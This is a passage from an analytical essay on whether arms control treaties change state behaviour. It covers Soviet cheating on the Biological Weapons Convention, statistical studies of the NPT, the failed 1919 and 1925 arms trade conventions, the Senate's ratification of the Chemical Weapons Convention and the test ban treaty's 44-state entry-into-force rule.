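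Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because cheating on them brings larger gains. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them equally. If one cheats, it gains for one period, and the other then abandons the deal for a set number of periods. A country has no incentive to cheat if the gain is smaller than its later losses, with each period weighted at 0.95 of the one before. Two periods of punishment count for 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times one period's loss, while permanent punishment counts for 19 times. In their example, two periods are enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

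The nuclear agreements of the 1970s fit the selection argument well. When the SALT I Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers, the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent by 1985. Total nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 percent, counting the cruise missiles the treaty permitted on bombers. Jozef Goldblat, an arms control scholar whom Downs and colleagues quote, saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides already planned to build.

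The INF Treaty and START I are harder to explain this way, because they required the two sides to destroy large numbers of weapons. Downs and colleagues accept that deep agreements with little enforcement exist. They reply that nobody can say how deep these treaties were, because that would require a comparison with the plans of a Soviet political system that had disappeared. This reply is reasonable for START I, which took effect only after the Soviet Union broke up, but weaker for the INF Treaty, because the Soviet Union destroyed its banned missiles before it broke up. However, Gorbachev's change of policy may explain both the INF Treaty and the destruction of the missiles.

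The landmine ban is another partial exception. Poland and Finland destroyed mines that they now want to replace, so they probably would have kept them if they had not joined.

Downs and colleagues conclude that demanding treaties need enforcement, not that treaties never bind. They suggest that admitting only states that can usually keep the rules may be one way to get that enforcement, which might explain why treaties with many members tend to be shallow. Their argument is compatible with the leadership view, because a country able to punish violators, such as the United States, would become more important as treaties became more demanding. However, it undermines the compliance statistics that supporters of treaties often cite.

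### Cheating by closed societies

The exploitation argument concerns states that sign treaties without intending to keep them. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, claims that the Soviet Union exploited the American habit of complying by cheating to get ahead. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks Russia and China will do the same because they want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France, and in Trachtenberg's view it cannot get a useful one with its adversaries.

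Eric Edelman, another former Pentagon official, emphasises the difference between open and closed societies. His brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), describes this difference as an obstacle to nuclear agreements since the start of the atomic age. It is easier to hide a forbidden weapon in a country without a free press or an independent legislature.

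His main recent example is the INF Treaty. From 2005, Russian officials complained that it barred Russia from missiles that China, Pakistan and Iran could build. In 2007, Russia and the United States proposed at the United Nations that other countries accept the same limits, but none would. In about 2008, according to Edelman, Russia apparently decided to develop missiles in the forbidden range. American officials under two presidents then tried for more than five years to get Russia to comply, and failed.

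The naval treaties only partly support the claim that open societies comply and closed ones cheat. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues quote, found that Japan broke the Washington Naval Treaty "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew of or suspected. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than announced, as was Italy's *Gorizia*. But two American aircraft carriers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, also weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000. The United States justified the excess with a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Downs and colleagues also mistakenly list the battleship *Yamato* as a Japanese violation, though Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

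Some of the evidence for exploitation involves no cheating. Trachtenberg points out that the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large missiles able to attack American forces came after the ABM Treaty of 1972. This disappointed Americans who had expected restraint in return for giving up missile defences, but neither that treaty nor the accompanying Interim Agreement capped warheads. The build-up is therefore better evidence that the agreements required little than that the Soviet Union violated them.

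Real violations also did less damage than the sceptics suggest. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) note that the Soviet Union violated SALT II by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting missile test data, and violated the ABM Treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty while these disputes were unresolved. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to use them, and North Korea's departure from the NPT did not start a rush for nuclear weapons.

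A treaty that a rival partly breaks may still be worth keeping. The Open Skies Treaty allows members to make surveillance flights over each other's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but the flights still gave it information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. According to Egel and Vaynman, such information is easier to share with other governments than secret intelligence. These benefits do not show that the violations were harmless.

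Edelman still thinks arms control can work when rivals also address the political quarrel behind their weapons, as the naval powers tried to do in 1922 by combining naval limits with an agreement on China. Trachtenberg sees no such opportunity with Russia or China today.

The two sceptical arguments are hard to apply to the same state, because a state that signs only what it already plans to do has no reason to cheat. Both can be right about the same treaty only if they describe different members, as they did with biological weapons.

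### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty banning them. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer states would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, so it gave up almost nothing when it later joined the treaty, as the selection argument predicts.

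Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, with a procedure for the United Nations to investigate their alleged use. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left this procedure out. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, its three depositaries, had ratified it. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification.

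The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that members consult each other and exchange information voluntarily. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action. The Soviet government opposed inspections, and American officials doubted that inspections would work. They also thought they had little to lose, because the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

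Satellites were not much help either, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can use the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons, and a small sample can produce a military stock within weeks. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of detecting a secret programme was low. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so it could not threaten to resume making them without reversing a policy it had adopted for its own reasons.

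The Soviet Union was a depositary of the convention, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Alongside its military laboratories, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme, the largest of its kind in history, came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The first strong public evidence came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but it could not demand an inspection, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation for years.

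Defectors then revealed how large the programme was. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. American and British leaders used Pasechnik's account to press Gorbachev in private. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's main military laboratories.

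Once the programme was exposed, the treaty gave the American and British governments a legal basis for demanding an explanation, but it had neither stopped the programme nor detected it. American membership did not secure Soviet compliance, and nobody could check compliance under the treaty that American leadership had produced.

In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to fill this gap. The draft would have required governments to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheater but would expose commercial secrets and research on defences against biological attack. Wasil and colleagues emphasize the commercial concern. Companies worried that an inspector could learn how they made a valuable drug.

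The American objections had some merit, since inspectors could easily mistake legitimate research for weapons work or miss a small hidden laboratory. But the draft would have made a programme on the Soviet scale harder to conceal. The negotiations worked by consensus, and the other governments did not adopt the text elsewhere without the United States, as supporters of the landmine ban had done four years earlier. A system without it would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry. American participation therefore mattered more for verifying this treaty than for compliance with it.

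The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but gave it until the next review conference, due by 2027. In December 2026 the convention still had no system for verifying compliance.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave few details. Software could compare official declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and flag inconsistencies for experts to examine. But it could not inspect a closed laboratory, and Biopreparat's managers would have tried to keep incriminating records away from it. Governments would still have to decide what access to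 give, which was the difficulty in 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the sceptics' best case because it supports both of their arguments. The United States had already given up the weapons, and the Soviet Union signed and cheated. But one failure cannot show that treaties never change behaviour, especially when the treaty had no inspections and no credible penalty. A better test would cover many countries and include an estimate of what each would have done without a treaty.

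### Statistical tests of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have tested the selection argument most thoroughly on the NPT. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But the ten imaginary states produced a similarly good record. The political scientist Richard Betts, one of the sceptics the essay discusses, argued that the treaty is an effect of nuclear restraint and not its cause.

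Another essay in the series, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, divides the treaty's members into three types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly. Some wanted them but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies, the offer of civilian technology or fear of becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of sanctions or force then hindered them. In others, a later government wanted the bomb but hesitated to withdraw, because expelling inspectors would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but a membership list does not show which type a state is, and states of those two types have good reason to pretend to be the first.

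Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the NPT, and used this estimate and other characteristics as an indirect measure of its interest in nuclear weapons. They then compared members with very similar non-members. In the ten-state example, this would mean comparing the reluctant seventh member with the holdout most like it, and leaving out the six that never wanted the weapon.

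Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. They also found that membership reduced the chance of acquiring the weapons.

The difference is large, but researchers can match countries only on what they can measure. A government that has secretly decided against the bomb may look the same in the data as one that still wants it. If the first is more likely to join, researchers will credit the treaty for a decision already made. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and most did so in secret, so new evidence about when a programme began or ended could also change the estimates. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer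 so far, but warns that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify from historical data.

Jeffrey Kaplow asked instead why some members cheat and others do not. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), he argues that governments are unsure whether other members are complying and judge this partly by the treaty's track record. A state becomes more willing to comply after years with few violations and more likely to cheat when cheating is widespread. He tested an early version of the idea in a working paper, Kaplow (2013), using data on violations of the non-proliferation rules, and found strong support for it. The book tests it on nuclear weapons programmes among NPT members and traces the same reasoning in Japan's debates over whether to build the bomb.

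Because Kaplow's test compares members with each other, differences between states that join and states that stay out cannot produce the result. The finding also counts against a simple version of the selection argument, since a government that was only doing what it had always planned would have no reason to care how well other members behaved. But the track record does not vary at random. A period of international tension could push several states towards nuclear weapons, and earlier violations would then predict later ones even if no government was reacting to them. Kaplow's result concerns how members respond to one another, so it does not measure how many more nuclear powers there would be if the treaty had never existed.

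Neither study can fully separate the treaty's effect from that of American pressure. The United States often pressed the same government both to sign the treaty and to give up its weapons work, as it did with South Korea in the 1970s. Researchers comparing members with non-members would credit the treaty with restraint that American threats had produced, unless they could measure those threats. Kaplow's test has a similar problem because violations may be rare in the years when the United States is most willing to punish them.

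There is good reason to think the pressure mattered. *The End of Inhibition?* (Bell et al., 2023) attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy partly to the country's military and economic power and its strong position in civilian nuclear energy, which let Washington change what other states stood to gain or lose from seeking the bomb. It also credits agreement between the American parties, which made threats and promises believable over many years. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* points out that both superpowers had their own reasons to keep their allies from going nuclear during the Cold War, and this may have restrained those allies more than the treaty did.

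American pressure is as hard to measure as the treaty's effect. Leaders who expect sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so the most effective threats leave little evidence, as reviewers of Nicholas Miller's research noted in a roundtable published by ISSF. The treaty and American pressure also reinforce each other. Washington can cite inspection reports and a broken promise under the treaty, and the prospect of American sanctions gives other governments a reason to take the promise seriously. Gibbons's case histories can sometimes show which influence came first, but they cannot establish an average effect across all members.

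The statistical evidence makes it unlikely that the NPT merely recorded decisions governments had already made, but it does not show how much of their restraint would have survived without the United States.

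## Can a treaty become law before the United States joins?

Each treaty's text shows whether it needed American consent to take legal force, which is easier to establish than how much restraint depended on American pressure. Unlike the nuclear test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention and two arms trade conventions, signed in 1919 and 1925, could take effect without the United States. Both arms trade conventions still failed, partly because other governments would not ratify them unless the United States did too.

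### The Saint-Germain convention of 1919

The First World War left huge stocks of surplus weapons, and the victorious powers did not want these weapons to reach their colonies. In September 1919 the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and other states signed a convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye to control the arms trade. Parties would export weapons of war, such as artillery and machine guns, only to meet their own governments' needs or those of other parties. They would also restrict shipments of other firearms to most of Africa and much of the Middle East. An office under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, would keep records of the trade.

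Under Article 26 of the text in the UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1919), each signatory that deposited its ratification became bound to any others that had already done so. The article set no minimum number of ratifications and named no required states, so the condition for entry into force was very easy to meet. Greece and China both ratified in 1920, so on the text alone the convention bound them to each other from that year. But the official treaty record, UK Parliament's *Convention for the control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition*, gives no date of entry into force and lists no ratification by any of the great powers that made most of the world's arms.

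The United States formally answered the League in July 1922. The U.S. State Department's note, *Secretary of State to the Secretary General of the League of Nations* (1922), expressed "cordial sympathy" with efforts to restrict the arms trade but gave no reasons for refusing to ratify the convention. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes explained them privately in a letter, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*. He thought the convention mainly served to keep weapons out of territories where Britain, France and Italy had interests. He also thought it would do little to reduce arms production, because parties could go on making weapons for themselves and their colonies.

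Hughes objected most to the ban on selling weapons of war to states outside the convention. The ban would prevent the United States from arming a Latin American neighbour that had not joined, or a people rising against oppression, and he doubted that a nation "born of revolution" could accept that. He also expected trouble in the Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League. The League would control the records office and receive annual reports, and its council could decide whether a state that had broken its guarantees might again import arms across a neighbour's territory.

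Hughes told Harding in a private letter that reservations might have dealt with the League clauses if they had been the only problem. A fuller American note, in the British Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 5 'Arms Traffic Convention.'*, instead said these clauses were so intertwined with the rest of the convention that a non-member could not ratify it. The note added that the government could not promise to obtain the laws needed to penalise private arms makers. The letter is probably the better guide to Hughes's motives, and it treats the League as a secondary objection. Commerce also mattered. In *The Secretary of War (Weeks) to the Secretary of State*, Weeks saw no obvious military advantage in ratifying and pointed out that the ban might cut off American manufacturers' considerable trade with some countries.

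Other arms producers did make their ratification depend on the United States, though not all in the same terms. The League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923) reproduces their positions. Britain would ratify once all the other principal powers were willing. The French parliament had authorised ratification, but the government was waiting for the principal signatories to act. Japan promised to follow the other powers. Italy mentioned only the need for its own parliament's approval. The League concluded that the conditions seemed to refer "especially" to the United States, which had signed but not yet replied. According to Time's *The League of Nations*, the League wrote to Washington in 1923 that the American refusal was keeping Britain, France and Italy from ratifying. The British and French replies support that claim better than the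 Italian one does.

The exporters had a commercial reason to wait for each other. A country that stops selling arms loses its customers to one that keeps selling, and the buyers still get their weapons. British law already required a licence to export these arms, so ratification would have changed little at home. But it would have committed Britain to limits that its American competitors had not accepted. Some governments may also have used the American refusal as an excuse not to ratify.

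In 1921 the League's Secretary-General, Drummond, suggested that any government with doubts could ratify on condition that its ratification took effect only when other signatories had ratified too (*Secretary General of the League of Nations to the Secretary of State*). He meant to speed up ratification, but his suggestion encouraged governments to wait, because a government that accepted it had no reason to go first.

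The signatories had also declared in a protocol that acting against the convention before it came into force would be contrary to its spirit. The British minister Andrew Bonar Law told the House of Commons in June 1920 that some countries' laws made this declaration hard to carry out, according to Hansard (1920). By that December, a League committee had found that the convention had affected only shipments to the special zones in Africa and Asia. Compliance was therefore greatest where the colonial powers wanted to keep weapons out anyway, as the selection argument predicts.

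### The replacement of 1925

The League decided that a new convention would be useless without the United States, so it asked Washington what terms it would accept. The United States and other governments agreed on a text in Geneva in June 1925, at the conference that also produced the protocol on poison gas. The new convention gave the League no part in carrying it out, which removed one American objection. It would take effect four months after any 14 states had ratified it.

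Fourteen was a low number, but the exporters again attached conditions. Hansard (1926) records that in November 1926 the British government said it would be inadvisable to ratify unless the other producers did so at the same time. It had put this to eleven governments, among them the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and their replies offered no immediate prospect of agreement. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, gave much the same answer in Hansard (1928). Britain was now waiting for a whole group of competitors, so American ratification alone would not have satisfied it.

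The US Senate approved the 1925 convention in June 1934 with a condition of the same sort. The convention would not take effect for the United States until it was in force for Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*. The United States was now waiting for Britain, which had been waiting for it. Anthony Eden told the Commons the same month that only nine ratifications or accessions were effective, and that several other states had ratified with conditions that were still unmet, according to Hansard (1934).

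A second reservation, which protected any sovereign rights Persia might have in the Persian Gulf, caused further delay. The Secretary of State complained in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the Senate Committee* (U.S. State Department) that the reservation rested on a misunderstanding of the convention and the region, and the Senate reconsidered it in 1935. That June the State Department sent the President's ratification to Paris. France replied that it could not count a conditional ratification among the fourteen (Marriner, 1935, *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State*). The convention never came into force.

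Other countries could also block a treaty in these years. In 1922 the United States signed a treaty with Britain, France, Italy and Japan that restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships and banned poison gas in war. All five had to ratify it. The Senate consented within two months, but France refused, for reasons unrelated to gas, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute. France's objection to the submarine rules therefore also kept the gas ban from becoming law, until the Geneva Protocol revived it under a rule that let each state join on its own.

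### Hungary starts the clock

Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996, which started the 180-day wait before it took effect. Seven weeks earlier, the Clinton administration had called off a Senate vote that it expected to lose. The convention would now become law on 29 April 1997, whether or not the Senate approved it.

The negotiators had also put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. Only parties can sit on the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the convention, and only their citizens can serve as its inspectors. Parties may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with outsiders. After three years, they also had to stop trading with outsiders in a second group of chemicals, which have industrial uses but can be ingredients for weapons. As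 SIPRI points out, the deadlines for destroying chemical weapons ran from the convention's entry into force, so a country that joined late would have less time to meet them.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright pressed for a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In remarks reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997), she warned that if the United States stayed out, it could not inspect other countries or sit on the governing board, and its chemical industry would lose $600 million of business a year. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador who had helped negotiate the text, said other governments felt betrayed that a country that had led the talks might not join.

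Opponents replied that there was no real deadline. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Spring (1997) called 29 April an artificial date that the administration had concocted to rush the Senate, since the United States could ratify at any time afterwards. Spring also argued that inspectors could not reliably detect small violations, that China or Russia could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, and that giving up its own chemical weapons would leave the United States less able to deter a chemical attack.

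Spring was right about the law, and the disadvantages of joining late would have come more slowly than Albright implied. A late member could still have supplied inspectors and sought a council seat, and the wider trade ban did not begin until April 2000. But the treaty text and Hungary's ratification had set the date, not the administration. If the United States had missed it, it would have had no vote on 6 May, when the members were due to meet to choose the first council and the head of the organisation. The argument about deterrence was weaker still, because President Bush had already committed the country in 1991 to destroying its chemical stocks, which it finished doing only in 2023.

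### The Senate vote of April 1997

The convention had been before the Senate since November 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline* shows that much of the delay had little to do with chemical weapons. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995, wanted to reorganise the State Department and related agencies. When his plans stalled that autumn, he stopped the committee's work on all treaties. In January 1997 he still wanted action on the reorganisation, UN reform and missile defence before he would take up the convention.

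The administration eventually agreed to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department. In mid-April the Senate party leaders, Trent Lott and Tom Daschle, agreed to take the convention out of Helms's committee and schedule a vote for 24 April. Opponents also got a separate vote on a domestic bill against chemical weapons, which let them oppose the treaty without appearing to support the weapons.

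Helms wrote the resolution of ratification, with 33 conditions. The leaders had agreed on 28 of them. The other five would have kept the United States out or caused serious trouble, and the deal allowed the Senate to strike each by majority vote. Leklem (1997), in *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*, describes them:

- China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state sponsor of terrorism had to ratify before the United States could join.
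- Russia had to ratify first, give up all work on chemical weapons and comply with an earlier agreement with Washington on destroying them.
- The President had to certify that the CIA was highly confident of detecting a violation involving one ton of chemical agent.
- The United States had to bar inspectors from states it considered sponsors of terrorism or violators of its export laws.
- The members had to delete or rewrite the articles on sharing chemical technology and defences.

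The demands about other countries' ratifications resembled the Senate's condition of 1934. They would probably have had the same result, except that this time the treaty would have taken effect without the United States. North Korea has never joined, so the first condition alone would have kept the United States out indefinitely. The Senate struck all five conditions and approved the convention by 74 votes to 26. Clinton deposited the ratification on 25 April, four days before the convention took effect.

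The 28 surviving conditions bound the President and did not need other governments' agreement. The resolution, as passed by the U.S. Senate (1997), withheld half of the American contribution to the OPCW's regular budget after the first year unless the organisation set up an independent oversight office. It barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, which weakened the inspections because it let the United States keep part of the evidence under its own control. It required yearly reports on other countries' compliance, and if a serious violation lasted more than a year, the President had to ask the Senate whether to stay in the treaty. The Senate also asserted a right to attach reservations, although the convention forbids them. Helms took some comfort that his side had made the treaty "much less harmful".

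The deadline probably explains why the bargaining ended in April, and the concessions explain why enough Republicans accepted the outcome. The Senate had held hearings for three years without voting, then voted within six months of Hungary's ratification. By then the presidential election had also passed, and Helms had won his reorganisation. Former Senate leader Bob Dole, who had opposed the convention as a presidential candidate, now supported it. Lott agreed to support it only after Clinton promised in writing to consider withdrawal if other members abused the articles on technology. Lott's stated reasons were the advice of military commanders, somewhat better access to information, and the credibility of the two presidents who had negotiated and backed the treaty.

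By SIPRI's count, 74 states had ratified the convention by 15 April, well over the number needed for it to enter into force. After the United States deposited its ratification, twelve more states joined before 29 April, including China and South Korea, bringing the number of original parties to 87. Some of them may have been waiting for the United States, but they also faced the 29 April deadline. Russia, which had the largest declared stock of chemical weapons, missed that deadline for financial reasons and ratified in November, so the convention was in force without Russia for its first six months. It could also have entered into force without the United States, but with less money, fewer experts and a weaker case for Russia to ratify.

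### Forty-four required states

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty knew the chemical convention's rule and chose a much stricter one. Article XIV requires 44 states to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. These were the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted to bind every country with the means to build a bomb, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

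Britain, China and Russia insisted most strongly on this rule because they did not want to give up testing for good while India remained free to test. American negotiators would have accepted a looser condition but went along with the other nuclear powers. India regarded the list as an attempt to coerce it, and in August 1996 it blocked the consensus that the conference needed to adopt the text. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. This bypassed India's veto in Geneva, but under Article XIV the treaty still could not enter into force unless India ratified it.

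A rule that requires all 44 states to ratify is hard to satisfy. If each state had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 10 percent (0.95⁴⁴). The chemical convention needed 65 of its 165 signatories. If each of those had a 50 percent chance of ratifying, again independently, the chance of reaching 65 would be above 99 percent. Governments do not decide independently, however, and several have watched one another closely on nuclear testing. China signed in 1996 and has seemed to be waiting for the United States. Pakistan has tied its position to India's. Indonesia once said it would follow the United States, but changed its mind and ratified in 2012.

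The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 under different circumstances from its vote on chemical weapons. Clinton had submitted the treaty in September 1997, and Helms had again refused to move it. When Democrats demanded action, Lott suddenly offered a vote within days, and they accepted before they had secured the votes. As defeat approached, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few determined opponents would not agree to one. This time, senators faced no deadline for joining. The treaty could not enter into force without India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed, so rejecting it did not leave the United States outside a working system. It also carried no trade penalties for countries that stayed out.

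Even so, a lower threshold might not have changed the vote. Many Republicans believed that the United States might need to test its nuclear weapons again, whereas it had already decided to give up its chemical arms. But if any 65 ratifications had been enough, the treaty would have become law for most of the world years ago, and American refusal would have affected only American obligations.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American refusal to ratify. In October President Putin said that Russia could mirror the United States, which had signed but not ratified, and both houses of parliament voted unanimously for revocation. Putin signed the law on 2 November. The step made little immediate legal difference, because the treaty already lacked eight required ratifications. Russia also remained a signatory and kept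 its monitoring stations running. But the number of missing ratifications rose to nine, so although the United States can block the treaty by itself, its ratification would still leave eight missing.

### Monitoring before entry into force

The signatories began building the verification system without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In November 1996 they set up a preparatory commission, the CTBTO, which required only signatures. Its planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations include 170 that measure vibrations in the ground, 11 that detect sound waves in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases that can leak from an underground explosion. The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts compare the signals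 and share the results with the signatories.

Seismic stations can locate an explosion and estimate its size within hours, but they may not show whether it was nuclear, since a large chemical blast shakes the ground in a similar way. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, but only if some escapes and the wind carries it to a station. On-site inspections are meant to resolve the remaining cases.

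All signatories share the cost of the verification system, based on their contributions to the UN. The United States has been the largest contributor, paying more than a fifth of an annual budget of roughly $130 million. It kept paying for the stations after the Senate vote because the data are useful to American intelligence and also available to other governments. In 2001, however, the George W. Bush administration stopped funding preparations for on-site inspections. The United States rejected the legal obligation but kept much of the verification, which would hardly have been possible if the system had needed a treaty in force.

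Since the treaty opened for signature, countries have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions, with two each by India and Pakistan in May 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed, and no signatory has openly conducted a nuclear test since signing. The comparison is not entirely fair to the countries that have not signed, because France and China finished their last series of tests in 1996, shortly before they signed, and the older nuclear powers had enough data from earlier explosions to maintain their weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. India and Pakistan did not have that advantage, yet they too have stopped testing since 1998, without accepting any legal duty to do so.

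The halt in testing has therefore not required American ratification, though it probably does depend on the United States not testing. Russian leaders have repeatedly said that Russia would not test first but would respond if the United States did. China would gain more from new tests than either country, because it has carried out far fewer.

### American statements on testing since October 2025

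On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear because the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for nuclear test explosions, and Russia had recently tested a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo without setting off a warhead. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned work consisted of "noncritical" explosions, which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast. The treaty permits such experiments, and the United States had been conducting them for years.

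Trump continued to suggest more than Wright had. In a television interview broadcast the same day as Wright's remarks, he said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States should not be the only country that didn't test. On 5 November, Putin told his officials to draft proposals on possible work towards Russian tests. Neither the United States nor Russia then carried out a nuclear explosion, but each had given the other a reason to prepare for one.

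In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, made the American accusation more specific. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it by muffling the seismic signal. China denied this. The CTBTO reported that its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that it did not have enough data to determine their cause. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of conventional explosive or more, and these events were well below that.

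The dispute matters because the treaty, as the United States interprets it, bans any explosion that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The United States has long suspected that Russia and China follow a looser standard. A very small test may be militarily useful and still escape detection. Inspectors might find evidence at the site, but the United States cannot demand an inspection under a treaty it has helped keep out of force. Its allegation about China is therefore a reason to doubt the monitoring network, but also to want the inspections that only entry into force would allow.

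American diplomats turned against the treaty at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026, but the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion by September. The Energy Department has estimated that it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented underground test, although it could arrange a simple explosion sooner.

### Thresholds and vetoes

A low ratification threshold puts pressure on states that have not joined, because the treaty can take effect without them. Hungary's ratification ensured that the Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect, so American senators had to compare membership with exclusion. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it, so senators could compare membership with having no treaty at all, as can the other eight listed states whose ratifications are missing. Such a list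 gives each state on it a veto, including the states its drafters most wanted to restrain. The United States tried to obtain a similar rule for the landmine ban in 1997, but the other governments refused.

A ratification threshold works only if states are willing to ratify before others do. The Saint-Germain convention had a lower threshold than the chemical convention, and it also penalised outsiders by barring parties from selling them weapons of war. But that penalty fell on countries that bought arms, while the convention's success depended more on the countries that sold them. Because the main sellers had not joined, buyers had little to fear from the ban, and Hughes treated it as a reason for the United States to stay out. The chemical convention's trade rules had more force because Germany, Japan, Britain and other large chemical producers had ratified before the Senate voted. American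 companies stood to lose customers, and the main industry association supported ratification.

A list of states that must ratify is reasonable when one outsider could defeat the whole agreement. Britain, China and Russia had reason to worry about accepting a permanent ban that left India free to test, just as arms exporters had worried about their competitors. Under a low threshold, they would have had to take that risk or stay out. The treaty might then have become law among many states that had never planned to test but few of the nuclear powers.

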